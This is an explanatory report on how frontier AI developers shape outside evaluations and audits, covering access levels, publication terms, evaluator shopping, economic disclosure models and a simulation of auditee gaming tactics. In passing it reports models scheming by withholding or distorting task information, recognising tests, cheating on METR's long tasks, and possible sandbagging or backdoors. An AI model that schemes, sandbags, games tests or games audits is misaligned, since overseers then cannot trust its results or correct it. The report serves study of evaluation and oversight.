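# How AI Developers Behave Strategically Toward Outside Evaluation and Audits

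## What outside evaluation of an AI developer involves

In an outside evaluation of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company examine its AI models or how it builds and guards them. This report covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the few other developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The evaluators include nonprofits, specialist firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They look for weak safeguards, behaviour the developer did not intend, and abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

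Developers also test their own models, and they know them better than outside evaluators do. But because developers sell these models, outsiders want a second opinion. Developers control much of how that outside evaluation happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary, that contracts were usually confidential, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment using non-public information. Laws have begun to limit this control without removing it. This report is about how developers use it, and in particular whether they use it strategically. Strategic here doesn't necessarily mean dishonest, only that developers choose in anticipation of how evaluators, customers or regulators will respond.

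### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the system a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An organisational audit checks the company's safety claims, security, internal use of AI and decision-making against stated criteria. An auditor might read the records of a release decision, interview the staff who made it, and check whether the company protects its computers as it says it does.

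A favourable model evaluation can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The evaluator may have tested the flagship product while a riskier research model, with wider permissions, runs inside the company. The company may change the filters or tools around the model a week after the evaluation. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm when other software chains many of its actions together. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without any of the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

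METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has had to explain this difference in relation to its own work. It ran early tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. METR replied that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything, and that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither entitled nor required to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform release decisions, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Anyone who believed that an auditor had approved GPT-4 was therefore overestimating the outside oversight of OpenAI.

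METR's work has since moved closer to evaluating the company as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, without tying the exercise to any model's release. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, some of them METR staff, counts an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance. At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch some of a company's mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two higher levels also aim to address deception, but the paper judged them not yet feasible, so audits available at that time could not settle whether a company had misled its auditor.

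### The developer's decisions

By the time a result reaches the public, the developer has usually made eight decisions, roughly in this order.

1. Whether to admit anyone. A developer that admits nobody before release leaves outsiders with the commercial product, whose filters can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Consent can also lapse. In its 2026 pilot METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Had the company with the worst findings left, the published picture of the industry would have improved while the industry stayed the same.

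2. Whom to admit. Evaluators specialise, and a firm that tests hacking ability is unlikely to discover that a model deceives its users. Commercial ties matter as well. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (one who works inside the developer's premises and systems for a period), and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator with other business at stake has a reason to write a mild report, whether or not it acts on that reason.

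3. When to admit them. A flaw that an evaluator finds before launch can delay the launch. The same flaw found afterwards can only prompt a repair, by which time users have been exposed to it. Testing very early has a cost of its own, since the developer may go on training the model and leave the results out of date.

4. Which version to hand over. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a test of weapons knowledge that the same model, without that training, would pass. METR's early tests of GPT-4 did not cover the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) received both the final version and one described as "railfree".

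5. What access to give. If the evaluator sees only final answers, a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not solve the problem or declined to try. The model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, can help to tell the two apart.

6. How to prepare. Bringing out a model's full ability takes suitable prompts and tools, work that evaluators call elicitation. The developer can share its own set-up, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to its Codex software, or it can leave the evaluator to improvise one in a few days and get a lower score from the same model. On a test of dangerous abilities, a lower score is the reassuring one. A developer could go further and train the model to underperform, which is a form of sandbagging.

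7. What the evaluator may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, agreed different terms with OpenAI in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the fact or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions a failed safety test, OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo finds no other proof. Readers may then learn that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

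8. What to do with the findings. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company describes how CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says such collaborations have produced real security improvements. Outsiders often have to take the repair on trust. After METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, from which a reader could not judge how well the repairs worked.

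### How much access, and what it can establish

Researchers have analysed the decision about access in the most detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three parts that a developer can grant separately: what the evaluator may do with the model, what non-public information the evaluator receives, and how long the work may last.

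With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals. Evaluators may also receive information about the training data, the settings of the deployed product, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

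| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, chain of thought, several versions of the model, safety filters on or off | Minimal in most areas: standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | That obvious weaknesses or dangerous abilities are present; basic assurance only |
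| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each output, the filters' responses | Substantial: adds product settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do; how safeguards stand up to targeted attack |
| AL3 | White-box: adds full internals and custom forms of training | Comprehensive: adds details of the training data and the full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Abilities and behaviours that outputs alone can hide; whether the company's reported results hold up |

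Black-box testing is much better at showing that a dangerous ability exists than at ruling one out. Nobody can try every prompt, and testers can miss rare answers even to the prompts they try. If a model gives a certain harmful answer to a prompt once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who samples it a thousand times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1000). With AL2 access, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability directly. Fine-tuning also helps, because a little further training can restore abilities that safety training had suppressed, which brings the evaluator closer to measuring the most the model can do.

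The case for white-box access rests mostly on research with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have used it on these models to detect possible sandbagging and to uncover harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted it on a closed model by January 2026. That has begun to change. Under one of the November agreements that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

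More of one kind of access does not make up for a complete lack of another. An evaluator who has the whole training dataset may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that would show up in the model's internals. Deep access is also mostly wasted if it lasts only three days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a figure of 20 days for evaluation, but actual windows have often been much shorter. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

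The meaning of the labels is not settled either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but places the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions at the second level, while Charnock and colleagues place both at the first. A developer's statement that it gave "AL1 access" therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator could see. All three levels describe the testing of models. An audit of the company also needs decision records, accounts of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews across departments, all of which Brundage and colleagues expect for even moderate assurance.

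### Whose aims are in play

People inside a developer want different things. Its leadership is responsible for revenue and release dates, and wants a result that customers and officials will accept without revealing trade secrets. How far such motives override safety is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and fast development above safety. OpenAI says it admits assessors because independent reports give people a clearer view of how companies manage risk, and because it made commitments under an accord at the White House.

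Safety staff may welcome an outsider who confirms a worry their managers have discounted. They also work to their managers' timetable. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so that it can launch on schedule.

An outside evaluator wants to find problems, but it also wants the developer to give it access again. METR has been unusually frank about these competing aims. It wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of its 2026 pilot, including the silent exit, and made it slower to push back on redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editorial care. Still, the prospect of future access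 was enough to influence METR in ways the companies could not have forced.

Regulators and the public want to know how large the risk is, and they depend on what the other parties release. Full disclosure would not serve them, because a precise account of a weak safeguard would also help attackers break it.

The last party on the list is the model. Even if it has no wishes in the human sense, it can behave during a test in ways that neither the developer nor the evaluator chose. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research that measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Additional training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the company cautioned that the results might be confounded, because models were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them. A year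 later, METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted apparent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success.

### When a choice is strategic

A developer that gives an evaluator five days with a new model is acting strategically if it expected a longer test to reveal something awkward, or if it thought any outside test, however shallow, would reassure customers. But it may also have set the limit for practical reasons unrelated to what the evaluator might find. Charnock and colleagues mention release deadlines and the staff time needed to supervise a long evaluation. They add that a model may change considerably over 20 business days, so an evaluator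 who starts early may end up testing something unlike the released product. The short test weakens the evidence equally in either case, because a week is often only long enough to find the obvious faults.

Developers may also have an innocent reason to limit the depth of access, since an outsider with deep access could leak a company's methods or have them stolen. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, argue that developers restrict access because of such security concerns, while evaluators lack information they need. The concern has some basis, as METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at METR itself in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

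A single short evaluation window is therefore almost no evidence of motive. A pattern can be stronger evidence, for example if a developer's windows shrink whenever its own internal tests have gone badly, or if it gives friendly evaluators more time than critical ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that fuller information or deeper access can partly compensate for lack of time, so a company that is merely in a hurry can show this by offering them. If it refuses those too, without a security reason, time pressure is a less plausible explanation. In any case, leadership usually sets the launch date, and can set it knowing how long an evaluation takes.

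## Economic models of the decision to admit an evaluator

When a developer turns an evaluator away, outsiders have to guess why. Since around 1980, economists have studied the similar problem of what a buyer should conclude about a seller who could prove how good a product is but doesn't. Their models show when a refusal should count against a developer and when it should count for little, though they cannot reveal a particular company's motives.

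### Why every developer might disclose

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the basic argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. A seller who expects buyers to think like this will reveal the true number, even a low one.

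The same argument applies to developers. Suppose each developer's model has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Quality means how safe a fully informed person would judge the model to be. An evaluator can measure it exactly and at no cost. Customers, investors and officials value each developer at the quality they expect its model to have.

If no developer admits an evaluator, outsiders value them all at the average, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would gain by admitting one. Once they do, only developers between 0 and 0.5 remain unexamined, and outsiders value them at 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by admitting an evaluator, which lowers outsiders' valuation of the rest to 0.125, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at the worst developer, which gains nothing by remaining unexamined.

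In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misstate them. He suggested that the same kind of model could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. He also noted that the proof requires the buyer to be able to check both the facts the salesman reports and a statement like "I have reported everything I know." An AI evaluator can often check the reported facts, but to check that nothing was left out, it would need to know about every test the developer has run.

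If unravelling worked perfectly, outsiders' suspicion would lead developers to admit evaluators without compulsion. But participation has been uneven, so at least one of the argument's conditions must fail in practice.

### When evaluation is costly

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied sellers who have to pay to disclose. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the condition that determines which sellers stay silent.

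Suppose an evaluation costs a developer 0.1, counting staff time, delay and the risk of leaked secrets. Let T be the quality at which a developer doesn't mind either way. If it admits the evaluator, it ends up with T − 0.1. If it stays silent, outsiders know only that its quality lies somewhere between 0 and T, so they value it at T/2. Setting the two equal gives:

T − 0.1 = T/2, so T = 0.2.

The worst 20% of developers therefore stay silent, and outsiders value each of them at 0.1. For any cost c up to 0.5, the threshold is 2c. Half the developers stay silent at a cost of 0.25, and all of them do at 0.5.

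A silent developer in this example can truthfully say that evaluation is too expensive, but it is also one of the worst developers. Cost and bad results can therefore both explain its silence. The cost leads some developers to stay silent, and this one is among them because its quality is lower than that of developers who face the same cost and do not stay silent.

Whether a cost prevents full disclosure also depends on how it varies across developers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that it does so only if some sellers would be worse off paying it than having buyers assume the worst about them. In the example, a developer with quality 0.05 that paid 0.1 to disclose would end up at −0.05, whereas it would get at least 0 by staying silent. If each developer's cost were instead a tenth of its quality, none would end up below 0, and unravelling would lead to full disclosure. A fixed burden,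 such as the staff needed to host an evaluator, therefore gives a weak developer a better excuse for not disclosing than a burden that grows with quality.

Jovanovic concluded from his model that the market produces too much disclosure and that governments should not require more. The example shows part of the reason. Four-fifths of developers pay 0.1 each, yet the average valuation across all developers is still 0.5, so as a group they have spent money only to change their ranking. But Jovanovic cautioned that his results seemed to depend on sellers being unable to misrepresent quality. The example also treats quality as fixed, whereas an evaluation that finds a flaw before launch can lead the developer to repair it, which benefits even people who never bought the product.

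### When a developer may have nothing to disclose

A developer can also excuse its silence more easily if outsiders can't tell whether it has any results. Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In their models, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news.

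Suppose half of all developers have no results, perhaps because no suitable test exists or no evaluator had time, and they can't prove it. Disclosure is free again. Developers that do have results publish them if their quality is above some threshold T. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer:

- those without results, who make up 0.5 of all developers and have an average quality of 0.5;
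- those hiding results below T, who make up 0.5 × T of all developers and have an average quality of T/2.

The average quality of the silent group is therefore (0.25 + 0.25T²) / (0.5 + 0.5T). A developer at the threshold gets the same valuation whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal T. Rearranging gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

So developers with results below about 0.41 keep them to themselves. 71% of developers say nothing, and about three in ten of those are hiding results. The developers hiding results gain at the expense of those that have none, whose average quality is 0.5 but whom outsiders value at 0.41.

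Developers find it harder to hide bad results as testing becomes normal. If only 10% of developers had no results, the threshold would fall to about 0.24. This is one argument for agreed standards that has little to do with the quality of the tests. Once everyone knows that a test exists and that a developer of a certain size will have run it, that developer can no longer credibly claim to have nothing to report.

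Smith thinks this kind of model fits drug trial results better than earnings forecasts, because investors can't predict when a drug company will get its results, while a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. Frontier developers are somewhere in between. Everyone knows that they test their models, but outsiders may not know whether a developer ran a particular test or got a usable answer from it. *Not Only What but also When* extends the model to two periods and finds that a manager deciding whether to disclose one result must also consider what they may learn later. A developer that expects a safer version next month therefore has a reason to withhold this month's result.

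### Choosing the test

In the models so far, the developer decides only whether to reveal a result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies someone who can choose the test but must report the result honestly. Its example is a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same numbers apply to a developer seeking approval for a model.

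Suppose 30% of models of a certain kind are safe, and neither the developer nor the official who decides on approval knows whether a particular model is. The official approves a model only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe, so she rejects every such model if there is no test and approves the 30% that are safe if there is a perfect test.

The developer can get twice as many models approved with a more lenient test that passes every safe model and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. Half of the 60 that pass are safe, which is just enough for the official to approve them. No test can get more than 60 approved, because at least half of the approved models must be safe and only 30 are.

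The test does not make the official right more often, even though she knows exactly how lenient it is and draws the right conclusion from a pass. With the test, she makes the right decision about 70 models in 100, approving the 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 of the 70 unsafe ones. She would also have been right about 70 if she had rejected all 100 without testing.

A developer can get this result without writing a dishonest test, by using an evaluation that is too short or makes little effort to elicit the model's full ability. Failing it proves that a model is dangerous, but a dangerous model still has a fair chance of passing. The official's best defence is to demand stronger evidence. If she approved only models that she thought 90% likely to be safe, at most 33 in 100 could pass, and only about three of those would be unsafe.

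Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer can't hide the test result. They note that medical journals enforce something like this by refusing to consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. They also show that the developer gains nothing from the option to hide the result, provided the official knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it reports. The official will treat silence after a known test as a fail, but she can't do that with a test she has never heard of.

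Even without control over the test, a developer can get a similar advantage when the audience faces a yes-or-no decision. Suppose again that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that an official approves any model whose expected quality is at least 0.6. If every developer revealed its exact quality, she would approve 40% of them. If evaluators instead certify only that a model scores "at least 0.2", the certified models have an average quality of 0.6, so she approves 80%. The best developers have no reason to publish exact scores, since they get approval anyway. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses how a limited set of choices allows this kind of withholding. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows more generally that, in the settings it covers, a sender who chooses what to disclose can come close to any result it could achieve by designing the test. A statement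 that a model falls "below our critical threshold" therefore deserves the same caution as a test with a low pass mark.

### Choosing the evaluator

A developer can also leave testing to an outsider of its choice. Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 model of certifiers showed that a monopoly certifier, paid by the seller, may profit most by revealing very little, perhaps only that the product meets a minimum standard. Sellers still pay, because buyers assume the worst about a product with no certificate. In his model, competition between certifiers can lead to fuller disclosure. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp were less hopeful about competition because, in their 2009 model of credit ratings, a seller can collect several ratings and show buyers only the best.

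Shopping among evaluators can produce a biased result even when each evaluator is unbiased. Suppose two honest evaluators independently score the same model, and each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low. If the developer publishes the higher score, it will be too high three times out of four, and 5 points too high on average. With three evaluators, the average error rises to 7.5 points. If the individual errors were 30 points, two evaluators would inflate the published score by 15 points on average. An audience could correct for this if it knew how many evaluators the developer had consulted, but confidential contracts can hide the number.

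Shopping for an evaluator therefore helps a developer most when honest evaluators disagree most, and in AI evaluation they can disagree widely. METR alone would have reached very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating.

Instead of collecting several reports, the developer can hire an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, and evaluators who want the next contract know this. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that the prospect of repeat business puts an auditor's independence at risk, although it also expects a private market to increase capacity and bring in a wider range of expertise. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could turn into "rubber stamping" if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves attention, but they found little evidence on how well such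 arrangements work and did not recommend one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer did not select. That would stop the developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, though the developer would still control what the auditors could see.

### Choosing not to know

A developer can also avoid bad results by not testing. In the example where half the developers have no results, a developer that doesn't test is valued at 0.41. One that tests in private can publish any result above 0.41 and withhold the rest, which gives it an average valuation of 0.59. Testing secretly and publishing selectively is therefore better for a developer's reputation than not testing, so a developer that prefers not to know its results must have some other reason.

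Legal liability may discourage developers from admitting an evaluator. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, unless the law requires documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. For example, if an engineer emails a supervisor about a design problem, the email may later be evidence in court that the company knew. An outside evaluator's report is a similar record, but harder for the developer to suppress.

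Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw. If a company releases a flawed model without knowing about the flaw, it pays $10 million in damages on average. If a record shows that it knew, it pays $50 million. Repairing the flaw costs $15 million. A company that tests will repair any flaw it finds, at an expected cost of $3 million (a fifth of 15). A company that doesn't test expects to pay $2 million (a fifth of 10), so not testing is cheaper. But if courts punished failing to test as severely as knowingly releasing a flawed model, the expected cost of not testing would rise to $10 million, and testing would be cheaper.

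Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this kind of incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies that suffer cyberattacks, and their insurers, sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would protect companies that report risks early. Such protection is difficult to design without also excusing companies for the harm they cause, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving blanket immunity to any company that obtains a certificate.

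People also avoid inconvenient knowledge when no court is involved. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants divided money with someone else and used uncertainty about the effects as an excuse for selfish choices. A manager with a launch date may be similarly tempted to avoid finding out about problems. But the participants were individuals playing for small stakes, and a company has lawyers, investors and safety staff who may press to find out.

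### The cost of delay in a race

Delay may be the largest burden an evaluation places on a frontier developer. If a 20-day wait lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1 in the example above, the worst 20% of developers refuse the evaluation. If competition doubles that loss, 40% refuse, even though no developer's model has become less safe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this competition, starting from the common industry objection that a lab which slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. In the model, labs' speed comes partly from impatience and disregard for the risk to others, and the rest comes from the contest for the prize. The size of the contest's effect is partly an assumption, because the paper fitted the model so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. The model predicts that the White House accord of September 2026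 will not slow the race, since the accord sets no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose its speed. The same reasoning suggests that a developer loses much less by waiting for evaluation if its rivals have to wait too.

Companies might agree to wait for an evaluation even without a rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. When neither is ahead, both pause as long as their technology is not too far beyond what safety research can handle, and both race once it is too far beyond. If the same is true of waiting for an evaluation, developers will be least willing to wait when their technology is far ahead of safety research, which is also when outsiders most want an evaluation.

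Delay is sometimes in a developer's interest, however. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab with a new AI system that would help both cyber defenders and attackers. In 80–95% of the scenarios sampled, the lab's best choice was to give the defenders early access. The scenarios depended on estimates from language models, so the percentages are a poor guide to real companies.

None of these models includes a developer deciding whether to let an outsider examine it, and other work on AI evaluation also stops short of that decision:

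- *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor checking whether a company has made its AI system forget certain data, but the company cannot refuse the audit.
- *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how well tests reveal dangerous abilities, and warns that a race could leave such testing underdeveloped.
- In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), the strategic player is the AI system itself.
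- *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest. It describes how its simulation could study companies that choose between real disclosure and "window-dressing", or that promise more than an audit would confirm, but it offers these as possible uses and reports no results for them.

The general disclosure models therefore have to stand in, with illustrative numbers in place of measured ones.

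### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

In Grossman's model, sellers tell the truth because the law or a warranty punishes them if they don't. An AI developer supplies much of the evidence that the evaluator uses, including the model itself, and the audits available by early 2026 could not rule out deliberate deception. Grossman's argument is therefore weaker for AI audits, because a bad developer can come forward with a flattering result, which gives outsiders less reason to think badly of developers that stay silent.

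The audience may also struggle to interpret the evidence. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer allows for this by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported, but real buyers may be less careful. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which describes an experiment on markets for AI systems of hidden quality, notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. For example, makers of healthy food tend to disclose nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) shows that when the audience processes information imperfectly, a higher cost of disclosure can, over some range, go with more disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't assume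 that cheaper evaluations would always lead more developers to agree to them.

The assumption that a developer already knows its own quality is only partly true. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT Agent before CAISI found two security holes in it. Admitting an evaluator is therefore a gamble as well as a disclosure, and the size of the gamble depends on the publication terms. A developer that must publish whatever the evaluator finds can influence the outcome only through the choice of test, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. If it can block publication, it can look at the result first and then hide it, like a manager in Dye's model. Private rehearsals make this worse, because a developer that has already run the test knows whether to invite an evaluator. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who learns in secret this way, and finds that the audience does best when only conclusive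 good news earns credit and everything else is treated as unproven.

The simplest models also assume that a developer wants the best possible verdict from everyone, which overlooks that a high score on a test of hacking ability may impress investors and alarm regulators. Smith cites work by Alfred Wagenhofer on firms whose good news could provoke someone to act against them. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results. Customers also disagree with one another, since a model that refuses many requests might suit a school and annoy a security researcher. de Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, found that an honest monopolist withholds no information of value to society when its buyers are identical, but may reveal too little when they want different things.

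Smith reports research finding that managers issue pessimistic forecasts more often than the voluntary-disclosure models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. A developer might admit a critical evaluator for the same reasons, so one that publishes a bad result may still be hiding a worse one.

### Signs of strategic withholding

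Behaviour that changes with the evaluation results, or that continues after the stated reason no longer applies, suggests strategic withholding rather than security worries, high costs or a lack of accepted tests. None of the following signs is proof on its own.

1. The developer will not commit to publication before the results are known. A company worried about secrets can agree in advance to publish the verdict and remove only sensitive details. One that insists on seeing the verdict first keeps the option of hiding it. A developer that distrusts a new test has a better case for waiting, but it can still announce that the test is taking place and say later why it thinks the result is unreliable.

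2. It publishes a test's results for one model and drops the same test for the next. The cost and the security risk will usually be about the same both times. If the test has become too easy to be useful, the developer can say so and name a replacement before running it.

3. It refuses to show the full results even to a body that can keep them confidential. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests giving regulators audit reports that the public can't see, as a way to protect proprietary information, and the workshop participants proposed something similar, with different levels of detail for different audiences. A developer whose only concern is leaks should find this much easier to accept than publication. Fear of liability is another possible reason for refusing, and a legal safe harbour would test it.

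4. It insists on picking the evaluator. Security can justify background checks, work on the company's premises and a short list of approved organisations. It doesn't explain why the developer must make the final choice from that list, or why it won't reveal how many evaluators it approached.

5. It pleads cost or delay, but still says no when someone else offers to pay or when its rivals accept the same wait.

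6. It claims that no reliable test exists while using its own results from similar tests to promote the model or justify its release. The claim is more believable from a developer that also gives those results little weight internally, and that helps outsiders to build something better.

7. It discourages staff from writing down safety concerns, or asks evaluators to deliver bad news only by telephone. Lawyers sometimes give such advice as a matter of routine, so this is better evidence if it begins just after a worrying result.

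## Models and simulations of gaming an agreed audit

A developer that has agreed to an audit can still influence what the auditor finds, especially if audits follow a known schedule. Suppose a developer must report every six months how often its model refuses harmful requests, and an auditor checks some of the reports. If the developer knows which reports will be checked, it could exaggerate the refusal rate only in the others. It could also base an exaggerated rate on so few cases that the auditor can't distinguish the exaggeration from an honest error.

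Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this situation with European law in mind. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report on content moderation every six months, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. The simulation would fit many other regulated industries equally well. Only the company does any gaming in it, although an AI system might also game a test without its developer's help.

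### The simulated audit

The simulation runs for 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. Each round has a true rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and this rate drifts slightly at random between rounds. The auditee reports a rate and the number of cases it is based on. If the auditor audits that round, it learns the true rate exactly and compares it with the reported rate.

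The auditor first commits to a complete plan, including what it will do if it sees something suspicious. The auditee then commits to its own plan, knowing whatever the auditor has disclosed. Neither can change its plan later. Getting caught has no consequences for the auditee, so it keeps misreporting as before.

Even an honest report can miss the true rate by chance if it rests on a sample. The auditor therefore allows a margin and flags a report only if:

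|reported rate − true rate| > ε + 1.96 × √(reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / n)

Here n is the number of cases and ε is any extra tolerance the regulator grants. The figure 1.96 sets the margin so that an honest report based on a random sample exceeds it about one time in 20.

Suppose the model refuses 45% of harmful requests, the developer reports 50%, and there is no extra tolerance. If the report covers 1,000 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points, and the auditor flags the 5-point misreport. If it covers 100 cases, the margin is about 9.8 points and the same misreport passes. Adding 5 points of tolerance would raise the margin at 1,000 cases to 8.1 points, so the misreport would pass without a smaller sample.

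Burnat and Davidson test five reporting tactics:

- **Delay:** the auditee reports the rate from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** it adds 5 points to the true rate every time, as a company might by settling on one flattering definition of an ambiguous measure.
- **Cherry-picking:** it makes five slightly different estimates each round and reports the highest.
- **Attrition:** when the true rate falls below 40%, it cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 5 points.
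- **Off-audit drift:** it reports honestly in the rounds it expects the auditor to check and adds 5 points in the others.

They test these against five audit policies. A one-shot auditor checks only the sixth round, and a periodic auditor checks every third round. A third auditor checks four randomly chosen rounds and announces them in advance. The last two policies are designed to correct particular weaknesses. One keeps the periodic schedule and also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. The other starts with audits in the fifth and ninth rounds, but the auditor checks every remaining round after finding a gap of more than 4 points.

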